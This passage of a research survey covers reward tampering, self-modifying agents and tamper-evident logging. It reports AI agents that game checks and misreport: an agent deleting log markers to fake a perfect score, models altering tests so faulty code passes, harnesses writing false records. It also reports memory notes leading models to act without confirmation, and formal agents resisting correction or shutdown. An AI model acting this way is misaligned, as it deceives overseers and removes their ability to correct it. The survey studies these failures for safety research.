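Everitt and colleagues show that changing an agent's model can reverse its reward. Two models may both assign a 90% probability to state 1 and 10% to state 2, but one may store this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If a robot's reward program reads the first number as the probability that the room is clean and gives that number as the reward, the robot receives 0.9 with the first model and 0.1 with the second, even though both models represent the same belief.

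| The robot's belief | Old model writes | Reward | New model writes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confident the room is clean | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| 90% confident the room is dirty | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

Under the new model, the robot gets more reward for a dirty room, even though both models represent the room as being in the same state and the reward program has not changed. Tampering can cause this, but so can ordinary further training, because both can change how a model encodes its beliefs.

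If the robot foresees that it will later act on a different model, it may try to keep its present model or change the reward function to match the new one. This would prevent the reversal, but it could also make the robot resist training that would improve its beliefs. Hibbard recognises the same problem. He wants an agent to keep updating its model and the utility function based on it, but the agent might calculate that stopping the updates would better serve its current utility function.

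Everitt and colleagues propose instead an agent that plans as though it will always use its present model. It has no reason to protect or alter the model, so engineers can retrain it freely, although they have to keep the reward program compatible with the model themselves. The agent also has no reason to overwrite its stored belief, because its present model predicts that writing (0.9, 0.1) in the file will leave the floor dirty, and the agent judges the plan by that prediction. A robot that maximised the reward program's future output would have a reason to overwrite the file.

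The result for this agent assumes a fixed reward function and a private predictive model, which means that the agent's beliefs affect the world only through its actions. If the manager can see the robot's map of dirty areas and sends a human cleaner to each one, the robot's beliefs are no longer private. It could then get a cleaner floor by marking areas as dirty without knowing whether they are.

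The reward program must also interpret the beliefs correctly. That is easy with two labelled numbers, but a neural network's belief state may consist of thousands of unlabelled ones, and the agent might find a combination that the program misclassifies as a clean room. Beliefs also can't contain information that the agent's history doesn't supply. If a model is trained to predict camera images, keeping track of the floor behind the picture improves its predictions only if the picture might come off.

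### Notes from harmless tasks

A memory can mislead an agent even if nobody has forged it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes that five Claude models and GPT-5.6 wrote during harmless tasks would mislead them in later ones. In each experiment, a model completed a scripted task and wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave the same model a new task in a fresh session, with the note, a transcript of the earlier session, or no memory.

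In one experiment, the first task was a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother. The later tasks had much higher stakes, and each contained a reason to check with the user before acting. The Claude models acted without checking in the following percentages of runs on everyday tasks unrelated to coding:

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
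|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 33.7 | 79.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 57.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 39.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 17.0 | 16.1 |
| Fable 5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

In one case, a user told Sonnet 4.6 to delete some test results without checking, and the model wrote a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Later, a user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The model questioned the account in all ten runs without the note, and applied the configuration in all ten runs with it.

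The model's weights were identical in both conditions, and nothing suggests that it wrote the note to change its later behaviour. The note would also pass a test of authorship, since the model did write it after a real conversation. The mistake was to turn permission for one deletion into a general rule. Liang and colleagues used a model to compare 599 such notes with the original instructions, and it rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instructions.

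Better notes alone would probably not prevent unsafe actions. Even notes rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in about 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest. Transcripts also increased unsafe behaviour, although they recorded exactly what the user had said and when. A model can therefore overgeneralise when reading a memory as well as when writing one.

Notes also affected how the models judged other people's work. After a user complained that uncritical feedback had harmed them, Opus 4.7 wrote notes about being rigorous. With these notes, it claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. If a model like this graded answers for a reward, its notes would be part of the system that determines the reward, and a new note could change the grades just as new weights could.

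Another experiment led models to corrupt software tests, a measure outside the models themselves. Over ten sessions, each model repaired outdated tests for correct code. The researchers then gave the model a correct test and faulty code that it could not edit. In 82.3% of runs with its notes, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3.2% of runs without memory and 0.8% with transcripts. Across the five Claude models, 79% of the altered tests had the same check as before but a wrong expected answer. Changing the expected answer had been the correct repair in the earlier sessions.

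The figures for individual models in this experiment are rough, because each came from only six sets of notes. Opus 4.8, for example, hid the fault in 8% of runs after five earlier sessions, 41.2% after ten and 17.8% after fifteen. Liang and colleagues also scripted the first tasks and chose later tasks that the notes should not apply to. The experiments therefore show that harmless notes can have these effects, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

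Liang and colleagues suggest storing each note with the circumstances in which it applies, and asking the user before relying on a remembered preference to do something irreversible. They also suggest training models to treat remembered preferences "as evidence rather than instructions" when the stakes are high. In the payment case, the note would still have been evidence that the user disliked interruptions, but it didn't record whether anyone had verified the account.

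## Logs kept for other readers

Unlike a false note, which misleads the robot that wrote it, a false log misleads someone else. Suppose the cleaning robot knocks a plant off a windowsill at 14:10 on Tuesday, and its activity log records the fall. That evening the robot deletes the entry. How much damage the deletion does depends on who reads the log.

### One deleted entry

In the simplest case, only the building's manager reads the log, on Fridays. If the robot deletes the entry about a plant it knocked over, its score, notes and weights stay the same, and the plant is still on the floor. But the deletion corrupts the manager's measurement of how the robot behaves. The manager may blame the window cleaner, or leave other plants where the robot can hit them. If someone restores the entry from a backup before Friday, the deletion does no harm.

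The manager cannot tell from the log alone that anything is missing, because a Tuesday with no accident would leave the same record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a similar example of a firm that states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the firm has lost the log that would show whether anyone approved it. Zhao calls the case undecidable rather than a violation, because someone may have approved the email. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. But as Zhao points out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

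Now suppose a program also reads the log and subtracts 10 points from the robot's daily score for each breakage. If the robot deletes the entry, it scores 80 points for the day instead of 70. The log is now a reward input, so the deletion is reward-input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Restoring the entry on Friday would correct the score, but by then training may have strengthened whatever the robot did on Tuesday, including the deletion.

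Rewarding good entries instead of penalising bad ones would remove the incentive to delete bad ones but create an incentive to invent good ones. A robot that earns 10 points for each room it logs as clean gains nothing by leaving a room out, but it can earn points by logging a room it never entered.

In the third case, the robot itself reads the log before it plans a route, so the entry is also part of its memory. Without the entry, the robot may drive past the same windowsill and knock down another plant. A robot that loses points for breakages therefore has some reason to keep the entry. This protects the log only weakly, because the robot can copy the entry into its private notes before deleting it from the log.

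Deleting entries can also be part of the robot's job. Suppose the disk is nearly full and the manager has told the robot to delete everything older than 90 days. Deleting the plant entry on day 91 is then ordinary maintenance, as long as no reader still needs it. But if an auditor reads the log once a year, or a program computes an annual score from it, the deletion corrupts a measurement. In that case the manager's rule is at fault, because the robot followed its instructions.

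The wording of the rule matters too. If the rule is to delete only entries older than 90 days, anyone can check whether the robot followed it. If the manager tells it to delete "unimportant" entries, the robot has to judge which parts of its own conduct matter, and it could delete Tuesday evening's entry about the plant without clearly breaking the rule.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In real systems, one log often has several of these readers. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program, which is built around a language model whose weights stay fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, and a separate model reads the log of a task that agent failed and proposes an improvement. The agent then edits its own code to make the improvement. The system tests the new version and keeps it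 if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a set of programming tasks, up from 20%.

When the agents' model had a very long input, it sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead of calling a tool, such as the program that runs software tests. In one example, it printed passing results for six tests that it had never run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of the system it developed with university researchers, explains that these logs became part of the agent's context. They served as its memory, so it later treated its code as having passed.

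The researchers then asked the system to fix the fault. They had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the model actually used a tool, so markers in the model's ordinary text showed that it was imitating a tool call. Each version of the agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it earned one point if it invented no tool calls, and a second if it also used tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

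Over 150 rounds, two versions stood out. Version 96 scored 1.67, equivalent to full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the original agent. One of these removed the markers from the log, although the instructions said not to change them. The checking function then found no markers and reported no invented calls, but the agent still had the fault.

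In the published code, the edit replaced three marked entries with a single unmarked one, which still contained the tool's name, its input and its result. A person could have learned as much from the new log as from the old one. The edit removed information that only the scoring function needed. The researchers had hidden that function from the agent, so the edit may have begun as a tidier way of keeping records that happened to score well. However, they found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see the checking functions.

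The edit in version 114 changed the logging code, which was part of the agent's own program. It affected the measurement because every later log lacked the markers that the checking function needed. Unlike agents that edit scoring code, version 114 left the checking function unchanged, and that function would still have worked on a log with markers. Calling the edit a change to the agent is accurate but not very informative, because every modification in this system changes the agent, including the useful ones.

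*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which presents a later system whose evaluators also evolve, describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as keeping its evaluation criterion fixed outside the self-modification loop. The fixed criterion did not prevent the false score here, because the agent's own code wrote the data that the criterion was applied to.

Version 96 is hard to judge, even though its score was honest. Before reaching it, the system tried several remedies, including deleting a tool call from the model's text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count version 96 as a partial cure, and this remedy does help the agent, which no longer reads invented test results in its context. But a researcher who used the cleaned log to count the model's invented calls would find too few.

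Sakana AI reports that the researchers caught the removal of the markers because the archive stores every code change. The agents could not modify the archive process, so this second record survived an edit meant to improve the first. The problem probably extends beyond this experiment, since Wang, Zhang and Shao also found agents changing how their own runs were recorded in their audit of self-improving agents.

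It is less clear how much the logs guide the system from one version to the next. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) examined 145 modifications from the system's main programming runs. Each modification was based on a failed task that the system had chosen at random, so He could compare repairs of that task with repairs of the agent's other failures. The new version solved the chosen task in 12 cases, compared with about 16 expected if the choice made no difference. Edits that helped with every failure equally would produce the same result, so the logs may still have been useful. In a separate experiment with a small model, feedback about a particular failure raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points compared with feedback about a similar one. A log can therefore work as memory for a self-modifying agent, but its details may not affect the next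 edit even when the agent is given the log.

### Chaining entries together

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. In practice, nobody can find two different texts with the same code. Each entry gets a hash computed from the entry and the previous hash:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

Suppose the plant is entry 3 of 5. If the robot deletes it and leaves the stored hashes alone, entry 4 no longer matches its hash, because h₄ depends on h₃, which depends on the missing entry. But if the robot also recomputes every hash from that point on, the new chain is consistent and the deletion can't be detected from the chain alone.

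The manager can expose the deletion by keeping a copy of the old h₅ somewhere the robot cannot write, since the recomputed chain will end in a different value. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what agents may do and can export the latest hash for this purpose. The copy protects only the entries made before it. If the manager copies the hash at noon each day, the robot has nearly 22 hours after the plant falls to delete the entry undetected, which includes Tuesday evening.

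Chained logs are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), added a secret key that changes after every entry:

Aₜ₊₁ = H(Aₜ)

The machine uses key Aₜ to authenticate entry t, then computes the next key by applying a one-way hash function H to Aₜ and a fixed label, and destroys Aₜ. A trusted machine elsewhere knows the first key and can recompute all the others. An intruder who takes over later gets only the current key and cannot run H backwards, so the intruder cannot forge earlier entries. The intruder can still delete them, but the trusted machine will notice when the two machines next communicate.

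Schneier and Kelsey state that nothing can protect entries written after the takeover. This is a serious limit for the cleaning robot, because if it runs the logging program itself, it controls the log from the first entry and could keep every old key. The method helps only if a separate program, outside the robot's control, writes the entries and destroys the keys.

Someone also has to check the chain, since tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log, as Crosby and Wallach point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They reduced the data needed for checking by arranging the hashes in a tree. For a log of 80 million events, proving that one event is present might take 800 megabytes with an ordinary chain, but took about 3 kilobytes with their tree.

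Deleting an old entry breaks a simple hash chain, even when the manager ordered the deletion. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover a short digest of each entry's contents instead of the contents, so the system can erase old contents, keep the digests and still verify the chain. It also adds an entry recording the erasure. Crosby and Wallach's design lets a logger remove old events under an agreed rule and prove that it removed no others. With either method, a reader can distinguish a permitted deletion from a secret one.

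### Entries that were false from the start

None of this helps if the robot never logs the fall, or writes "plant already on floor" at 14:10. The chain then protects an incomplete or false record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a chained log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to an agent's harness and then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification. The researchers also kept a separate log, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the harness's records with this log exposed all 28 as false.

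Records can be incomplete without any attempt to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran unmodified, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Reading a log carefully is a much less reliable way to detect alterations than comparing it with a second, outside log. Dai and colleagues altered some records in one place each. One model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37%. In a test on new runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, mechanical comparison with the outside log detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 untouched records.

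For the cleaning robot, a second log could come from a camera in the corridor or a sensor on the windowsill, as long as the robot cannot write to it. The log also has to cover the right events. A door sensor would show that the robot entered the room on Tuesday but not that it knocked over a plant. Zhao proves more generally that if a violation could have happened without changing any independent record, no sound rule can confirm that there were no violations. One reliably recorded violation is enough to refute that claim.

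An outside log can receive false data. In another of Dai and colleagues' experiments, the harness changed failing test results into passing ones before the model saw them, so the log of the model's messages contained the same false results as the harness's record. A log of the computer's processes still showed the failures, and it exposed the change in all 11 runs in which tests had failed. Whoever runs the outside log could also rewrite it, so the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls, which matched their log exactly.

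## Policy, weights and goals

The cleaning robot keeps its network weights on the same disk as its log. Deleting a log entry hides one accident, but changing the weights affects everything the robot does afterwards, including how it treats its camera, its reward file and its log. The robot may also have a utility function, its own standard for ranking possible futures, and it could rewrite that too. Whether it has a reason to change its weights or its utility function depends on how it predicts and judges the results.

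### Actions that choose a successor

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model such edits by giving each action two parts:

aₜ = (world action, πₜ₊₁)

or

aₜ = (world action, uₜ₊₁)

Each action combines an ordinary world action, such as a movement, with a choice of the policy π or utility function u that the agent will have at the next step. An agent that chooses the one it already has leaves itself unchanged.

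The model covers accidents as well as deliberate reprogramming. A humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code has selected a new policy, and so has a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. The agent can make almost any edit at any step. This deliberately exaggerates what a real machine could do, because an agent that declines harmful edits under these conditions should also decline them when fewer are available.

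The agent can select only policies that have names, such as computer programs. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, and each action now includes a policy, so a set containing every policy would have to be larger than itself.

Changing an agent's goal can produce any change in its behaviour. For any policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action follows that policy and 0 when it doesn't, so an agent that adopts this function will follow the policy.

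### Three value functions

The agent's choice of edits depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at every step, and γ again discounts later steps. Let hₖ be the history of world actions and observations up to step k, without any record of edits. Everitt, Filan and colleagues define three values for an action at step t, which are the expected totals of

hedonistic: uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …

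ignorant: uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …

realistic: uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …

The formulas for the ignorant and realistic agents look identical, but the agents predict their own later actions differently. The ignorant agent expects its current policy to choose all of them, whatever edits it makes, while the realistic agent expects each one to come from the policy it will have by then.

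| Agent | Utility function that scores later steps | Policy the agent expects to act later | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Current | Encourages it | Cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | None | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Current | Future | Discourages it | Resists correction |

Designers can build a hedonistic agent without meaning to. The reward-maximiser in the rocks-and-diamonds grid is hedonistic because it adds up future rewards as its future settings will calculate them. Ignorant agents typically come from dualistic designs, which assume that actions never affect the agent itself.

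The hedonistic agent's optimal plan is to switch to a utility function that gives 1 in every situation, whatever it then does in the world. Every step is then worth 1, so the discounted total reaches its maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The same result holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its future policy.

The theorem about the ignorant agent compares two policies that take the same world actions but differ in one edit. If none of the available policies depend on past edits, the two policies have the same ignorant value. The agent is therefore indifferent to the edit and may wreck itself by accident.

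The realistic agent does better because, if its initial policy maximises the realistic value, every policy it later adopts will choose actions as good as the initial policy's, judged by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a successor policy that would act worse after one particular observation. The agent gives every observation some probability above zero, so adopting this successor would lower its expected total utility compared with keeping its present policy. An optimal agent therefore rejects the successor, and the same argument applies at the next step.

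This theorem assumes modification independence, meaning that the agent's beliefs and utilities do not depend on which edits it has made. It also assumes that the agent knows what its edits will do, so it does not apply to a rover that fails to realise the rock could damage its computer. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own actions lead to. A chess agent that always opens with its king's pawn could adopt a policy that plays terribly after any other opening, because it will never reach those games.

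Hibbard proved earlier that at least one optimal policy makes no edits, but ignorant agents also have such a policy. The theorem about realistic agents covers every optimal policy, including those that choose arbitrarily between equally good edits.

### The chess agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. At each step it receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the agent's move was legal and whether either player has just won. The agent's utility is the latest reward. Because of a bug, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

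Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.6 a step. Honest play is then worth

0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step if it types the command, so it values the command at

1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

The ignorant agent expects to play and to judge its games exactly as before, so for this agent the command makes no difference. The realistic agent foresees that a successor with a constant utility function will have no reason to choose good moves. Suppose the successor would earn 0.1 a step. In the model, the agent can make a good chess move and an edit in the same step, so the first step still brings 0.6, and the command is worth

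0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.5

| Agent | Value of honest play | Value of setting utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The ignorant agent's second 6 is wrong because its calculation leaves out the change in its own behaviour. By its original standard, it would also get only 1.5.

The realistic agent can still make edits. It is free to adopt a faster program that makes the same moves, because that program is still worth 6. A designer could instead write a utility function that penalizes every edit, but this would also rule out harmless improvements.

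The theorem does not rule out the agent faking the chessboard, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out. If the agent can make the chess program send a reward of 1 at every step, doing so is worth 10 by its original utility function, so even a realistic agent has a reason to do it. The agent keeps its goal but receives false evidence, as with the delusion box. They use "wireheading" only for this kind of interference with incoming evidence or reward, not for changes to the agent's own utility function.

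### Small errors that grow

The guarantee for realistic agents also depends on perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider agents whose choices may fall short of the best available value by up to ε. Such an agent can adopt a successor that will do very badly in the distant future, because discounting makes distant losses look small today. By step t, the expected loss can be roughly as large as

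min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the most any agent could still gain. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound starts at 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 10 at step 45. Reducing ε to 0.001 only delays this until step 89.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate this much. If designers really care less about the future, the loss hardly matters, because its discounted value never exceeds ε. But they may discount the future only because long-range planning is too difficult, in which case they will care about step 45 when it arrives.

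Errors in the agent's knowledge do not grow in the same way. Suppose an agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With γ = 0.9, it loses at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it has been editing itself, because it never adopts a successor that looks worse under its own nearly correct utility function.

### Judging edits by the current goal

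The idea of judging edits by the current goal is older than these theorems. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own software. One part of it deals with the world while another searches for proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present code)

where u is its current utility function. Keeping the present code includes continuing the search, so the proof also rules out any advantage in waiting for a better rewrite. The machine may even replace u, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old u.

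This rule protects only the goal. Schmidhuber notes that if an environment gives the most reward for repeating one simple action as quickly as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine could still use a delusion box.

The need for proof is also a serious limitation, because the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, however useful, and a consistent system of this kind can never prove every true statement. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains that an agent's reasoning about its successors is hard to get right. The agent may approve obviously bad edits if its reasoning is so powerful that it becomes inconsistent, and it cannot approve obviously good ones if its reasoning is too weak.

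In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply the same rule, without the proofs, to agents that learn from reward. They call it current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. An ordinary agent adds up future rewards R(Sₜ; θₜ), each calculated with the settings in force at the time. At step k, a current-RF agent instead maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

and so uses today's settings throughout. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the starting settings wrongly penalise the diamond and reward the two rocks. By those settings, delivering everything is worth only −1 + 2 = 1, while delivering just the rocks is worth 2. Unlike an ordinary reward-maximiser, a current-RF agent therefore has no reason to flip anything.

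### Planning for a change of goal

A user may still change a current-RF agent's settings, and the agent's response depends on how it plans. Everitt and colleagues compare planners that consider how such changes would affect their later actions with planners that ignore that effect.

In the grid, a planner that considers changes to its settings predicts that it will deliver only the diamond if the user corrects them. Its present settings give that outcome a reward of −1 a step, and give delivering only the rocks a reward of 2. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the settings alone and delivers the rocks, for which the intended reward is −2 a step.

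A planner that ignores changes to its settings expects to deliver the rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to take the longer route around the user. It walks onto the user's tile, and the user corrects its settings. It then plans with the corrected ones, so it delivers the diamond and earns an intended reward of 1 a step.

The ignoring planner does the right thing because it is wrong about its own future and because the user happens to be on its route. If the user stood in a far corner, the planner would have no reason to go there and would deliver the rocks. It would also have no reason to avoid a settings tile on its route.

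The realistic agent considers changes to itself when it plans, and it protects its goal, which has drawbacks. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the function. If they meant it to learn its utility function gradually, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

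Suppose the cleaning robot scratches the floor, and the manager would add a penalty for scratches if they noticed. If the robot considers possible changes to its reward function, it has a reason to keep the manager out of the room. If it ignores them, it has no such reason, but it also has no reason to protect its reward program from a failing disk. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

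These results also require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read it, for example, the agent may have a reason to change it so that they trust it enough to cooperate. For planners that consider changes, the settings must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might edit them to see how the user reacts.

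Some existing learning algorithms behave like one planner or the other. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what happens when something replaces the action an agent has chosen. Suppose the best action in the kitchen is worth 10, but the robot usually ends up performing one worth 2. Q-learning, a common algorithm, values reaching the kitchen by the best action available there, so its estimate is 10. One version of another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the actions that actually occur, so its estimate is closer to 2.

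If a manager stops the robot in the kitchen, Q-learning has the advantage that the robot doesn't learn to avoid the manager. But Q-learning also doesn't adapt when the cause is a worn motor, so the robot keeps going to a room where it can't do its job. Methods that compare whole policies by the reward they earn do adapt to interference. Langlois and Everitt warn that such methods could favour policies that hide from oversight, or whose internal workings falsely look easy to interpret.

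An agent may also lose the ability to benefit from correction without resisting it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes how edits that raise an agent's present utility can undermine the conditions it needs for later learning. Suppose the robot keeps enlarging its network because larger versions fit its past data better. Eventually it may be able to memorise ten corrected photographs without learning anything about the next one. General guarantees of learning hold only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of the models it can turn itself into. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this argument to safety training, which also relies on a limited number of corrections carrying over to new cases.

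### An agent that only needs to survive

The chess agent could edit itself, but nobody else could edit it. Ring and Orseau drop this restriction by placing the agent's code inside the environment, where other events can overwrite it. They then define a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code c₀:

uₜ = 1 if cₜ = c₀, and 0 otherwise

They argue that a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box can come to behave exactly like the survival agent. In their example, the environment can replace the agent's program with only one other, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box's output to 0. The original program sets the box to give a reward of 1 while it is running. The agent therefore receives 1 exactly when its code is intact, so its utility function matches the survival agent's.

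The argument applies to an optimal agent that already knows how its environment works, though Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to end up the same way and consider the conclusion fairly general. But the result depends on what the simpleton does. If this replacement program also kept the box at 1, the agent would lose no reward when it lost its original code, and would have no reason to prevent the loss. The result therefore describes agents whose faked reward depends on their own continued operation. That seems likely for a robot that must continually keep a false number in place, but less likely for one that has permanently rewritten its reward program.

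An agent whose goal is to survive isn't necessarily curious about its surroundings. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that erases the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the survival agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries that action again, even if the action has since become harmless. A goal-seeking agent might first hide, eliminate threats or negotiate so that it can use the delusion box safely. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, but its goal requires it to learn as well as survive.

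The hedonistic chess agent could end up in a similar position, because after setting its utility to 1, it has a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old function. It might also resist being switched off or be indifferent to it, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which result.

### When learning counts as self-modification

All these edits are choices, but the cleaning robot's training routine constantly changes its weights without the robot choosing it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues do not count such ordinary learning as self-modification, and give Q-learning as an example.

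A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimated values and adjusts it after each step. Suppose the robot's estimates for cleaning the kitchen and the hall both start at 0.5, each task takes one step, and each result moves that task's estimate halfway towards the reward. If the robot cleans the kitchen and gets 0, the kitchen's estimate falls to 0.25 and the robot tries the hall next. If it gets 1, the estimate rises to 0.75 and the robot returns to the kitchen.

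The table has changed in both cases, but the rule for calculating it from the robot's history has stayed the same. In this model a policy maps whole histories to actions, so a single policy can describe everything the robot does. That policy calculates the table from the history, then picks the action with the highest estimate.

By the same reasoning, almost any self-modifying agent can be described as one that doesn't modify itself. In an appendix, Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that for every self-modifying policy there is an ordinary one that makes no edits and takes the same actions in the world. Even if a Gödel machine rewrites itself ten times, an outside observer can describe its behaviour with one fixed rule. So behaviour alone can't show whether an agent modifies itself. In the model, a self-modifying agent chooses the edit as part of its action, whereas a Q-learning agent chooses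 only what to do in the world.

Schmidhuber uses a different test. He defines a learner's policy as everything the learner can change, and calls the policy self-modifying if it includes parts of the learning algorithm. Q-learning fails this test too, but for a different reason: it never changes its own update rule. A system that always chose its own training examples but could never change how it chose them might pass the first test and fail Schmidhuber's.

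Both tests require a boundary around the agent. Tětek and colleagues warn that self-modification may have no formal definition for an embedded agent, because nothing clearly separates the agent from its environment.

### A model that writes its own training data

Some language models now take part in their own training, which makes the line harder to draw. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, present a system called SEAL, in which a model writes what they call a self-edit. In one experiment, the model reads a passage and lists some of its implications. A fixed training routine then adjusts the model's weights to fit this text:

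θ′ ← SFT(θ, self-edit)

Here θ stands for the current weights, θ′ for the new ones, and SFT for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given examples. The model with weights θ′ answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer training loop then reinforces the self-edits that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write better training material.

Without training on the passages, a model of about 7 billion parameters answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passages alone raised this to only 33.5%. Adding the model's own implications raised it to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%. With implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1, the model scored 46.3%. In another experiment, a smaller model chose its own learning rate and other training settings for visual puzzles. Its self-edits led to correct answers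 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before outer-loop training.

SEAL arguably selects its own successor, as the agents of Everitt, Filan and colleagues do. A self-edit serves only to determine the next weights, and the outer loop rewards it for how well the resulting model performs. Zweiger and colleagues point out that the state of their learning problem must therefore include the model's weights, although the model is given only the passage. Q-learning, by contrast, never rewards an action for the table that the action produces.

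The argument that excluded Q-learning still applies. The fine-tuning routine is fixed, so the starting weights, the passages, the self-edits and any random numbers used in training determine every later version of the weights. One rule can therefore map SEAL's whole history to its next output. A self-edit replaces the agent if the agent is the network alone, but is only another step in the agent's learning if the agent also includes the fine-tuning routine.

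Treating the network as the agent seems more useful for supervising such a system, because it draws attention to the network's influence over its successors. That influence is limited in the main experiments. During training, the routine tests θ′, then returns to θ and adjusts it to make successful self-edits more likely. The model therefore proposes temporary successors, while the outer loop makes the lasting changes. The experiments also don't show that the model plans for its own future.

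The researchers also ran a test in which the model kept its changes as it updated itself on one passage after another. Its performance on earlier passages gradually declined, a mild form of the self-damage that ignorant agents risk. The outer loop scores each updated model on its actual behavior, as a realistic agent would, but only on the current passage, so there is no reward for remembering earlier ones.

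SEAL is partly self-modifying by Schmidhuber's definition. The network chooses what to train on, and the training changes the network itself, but the system cannot alter the fine-tuning routine, the questions or the outer loop. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the software around the model. In both SEAL and that paper's experiments, self-edits are limited to training data and settings for a fixed routine.

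Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, remove more of these limits. They describe an ordinary learner as

πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ)

where rₜ is a performance score and I is a learning algorithm that never changes. Their own agent follows

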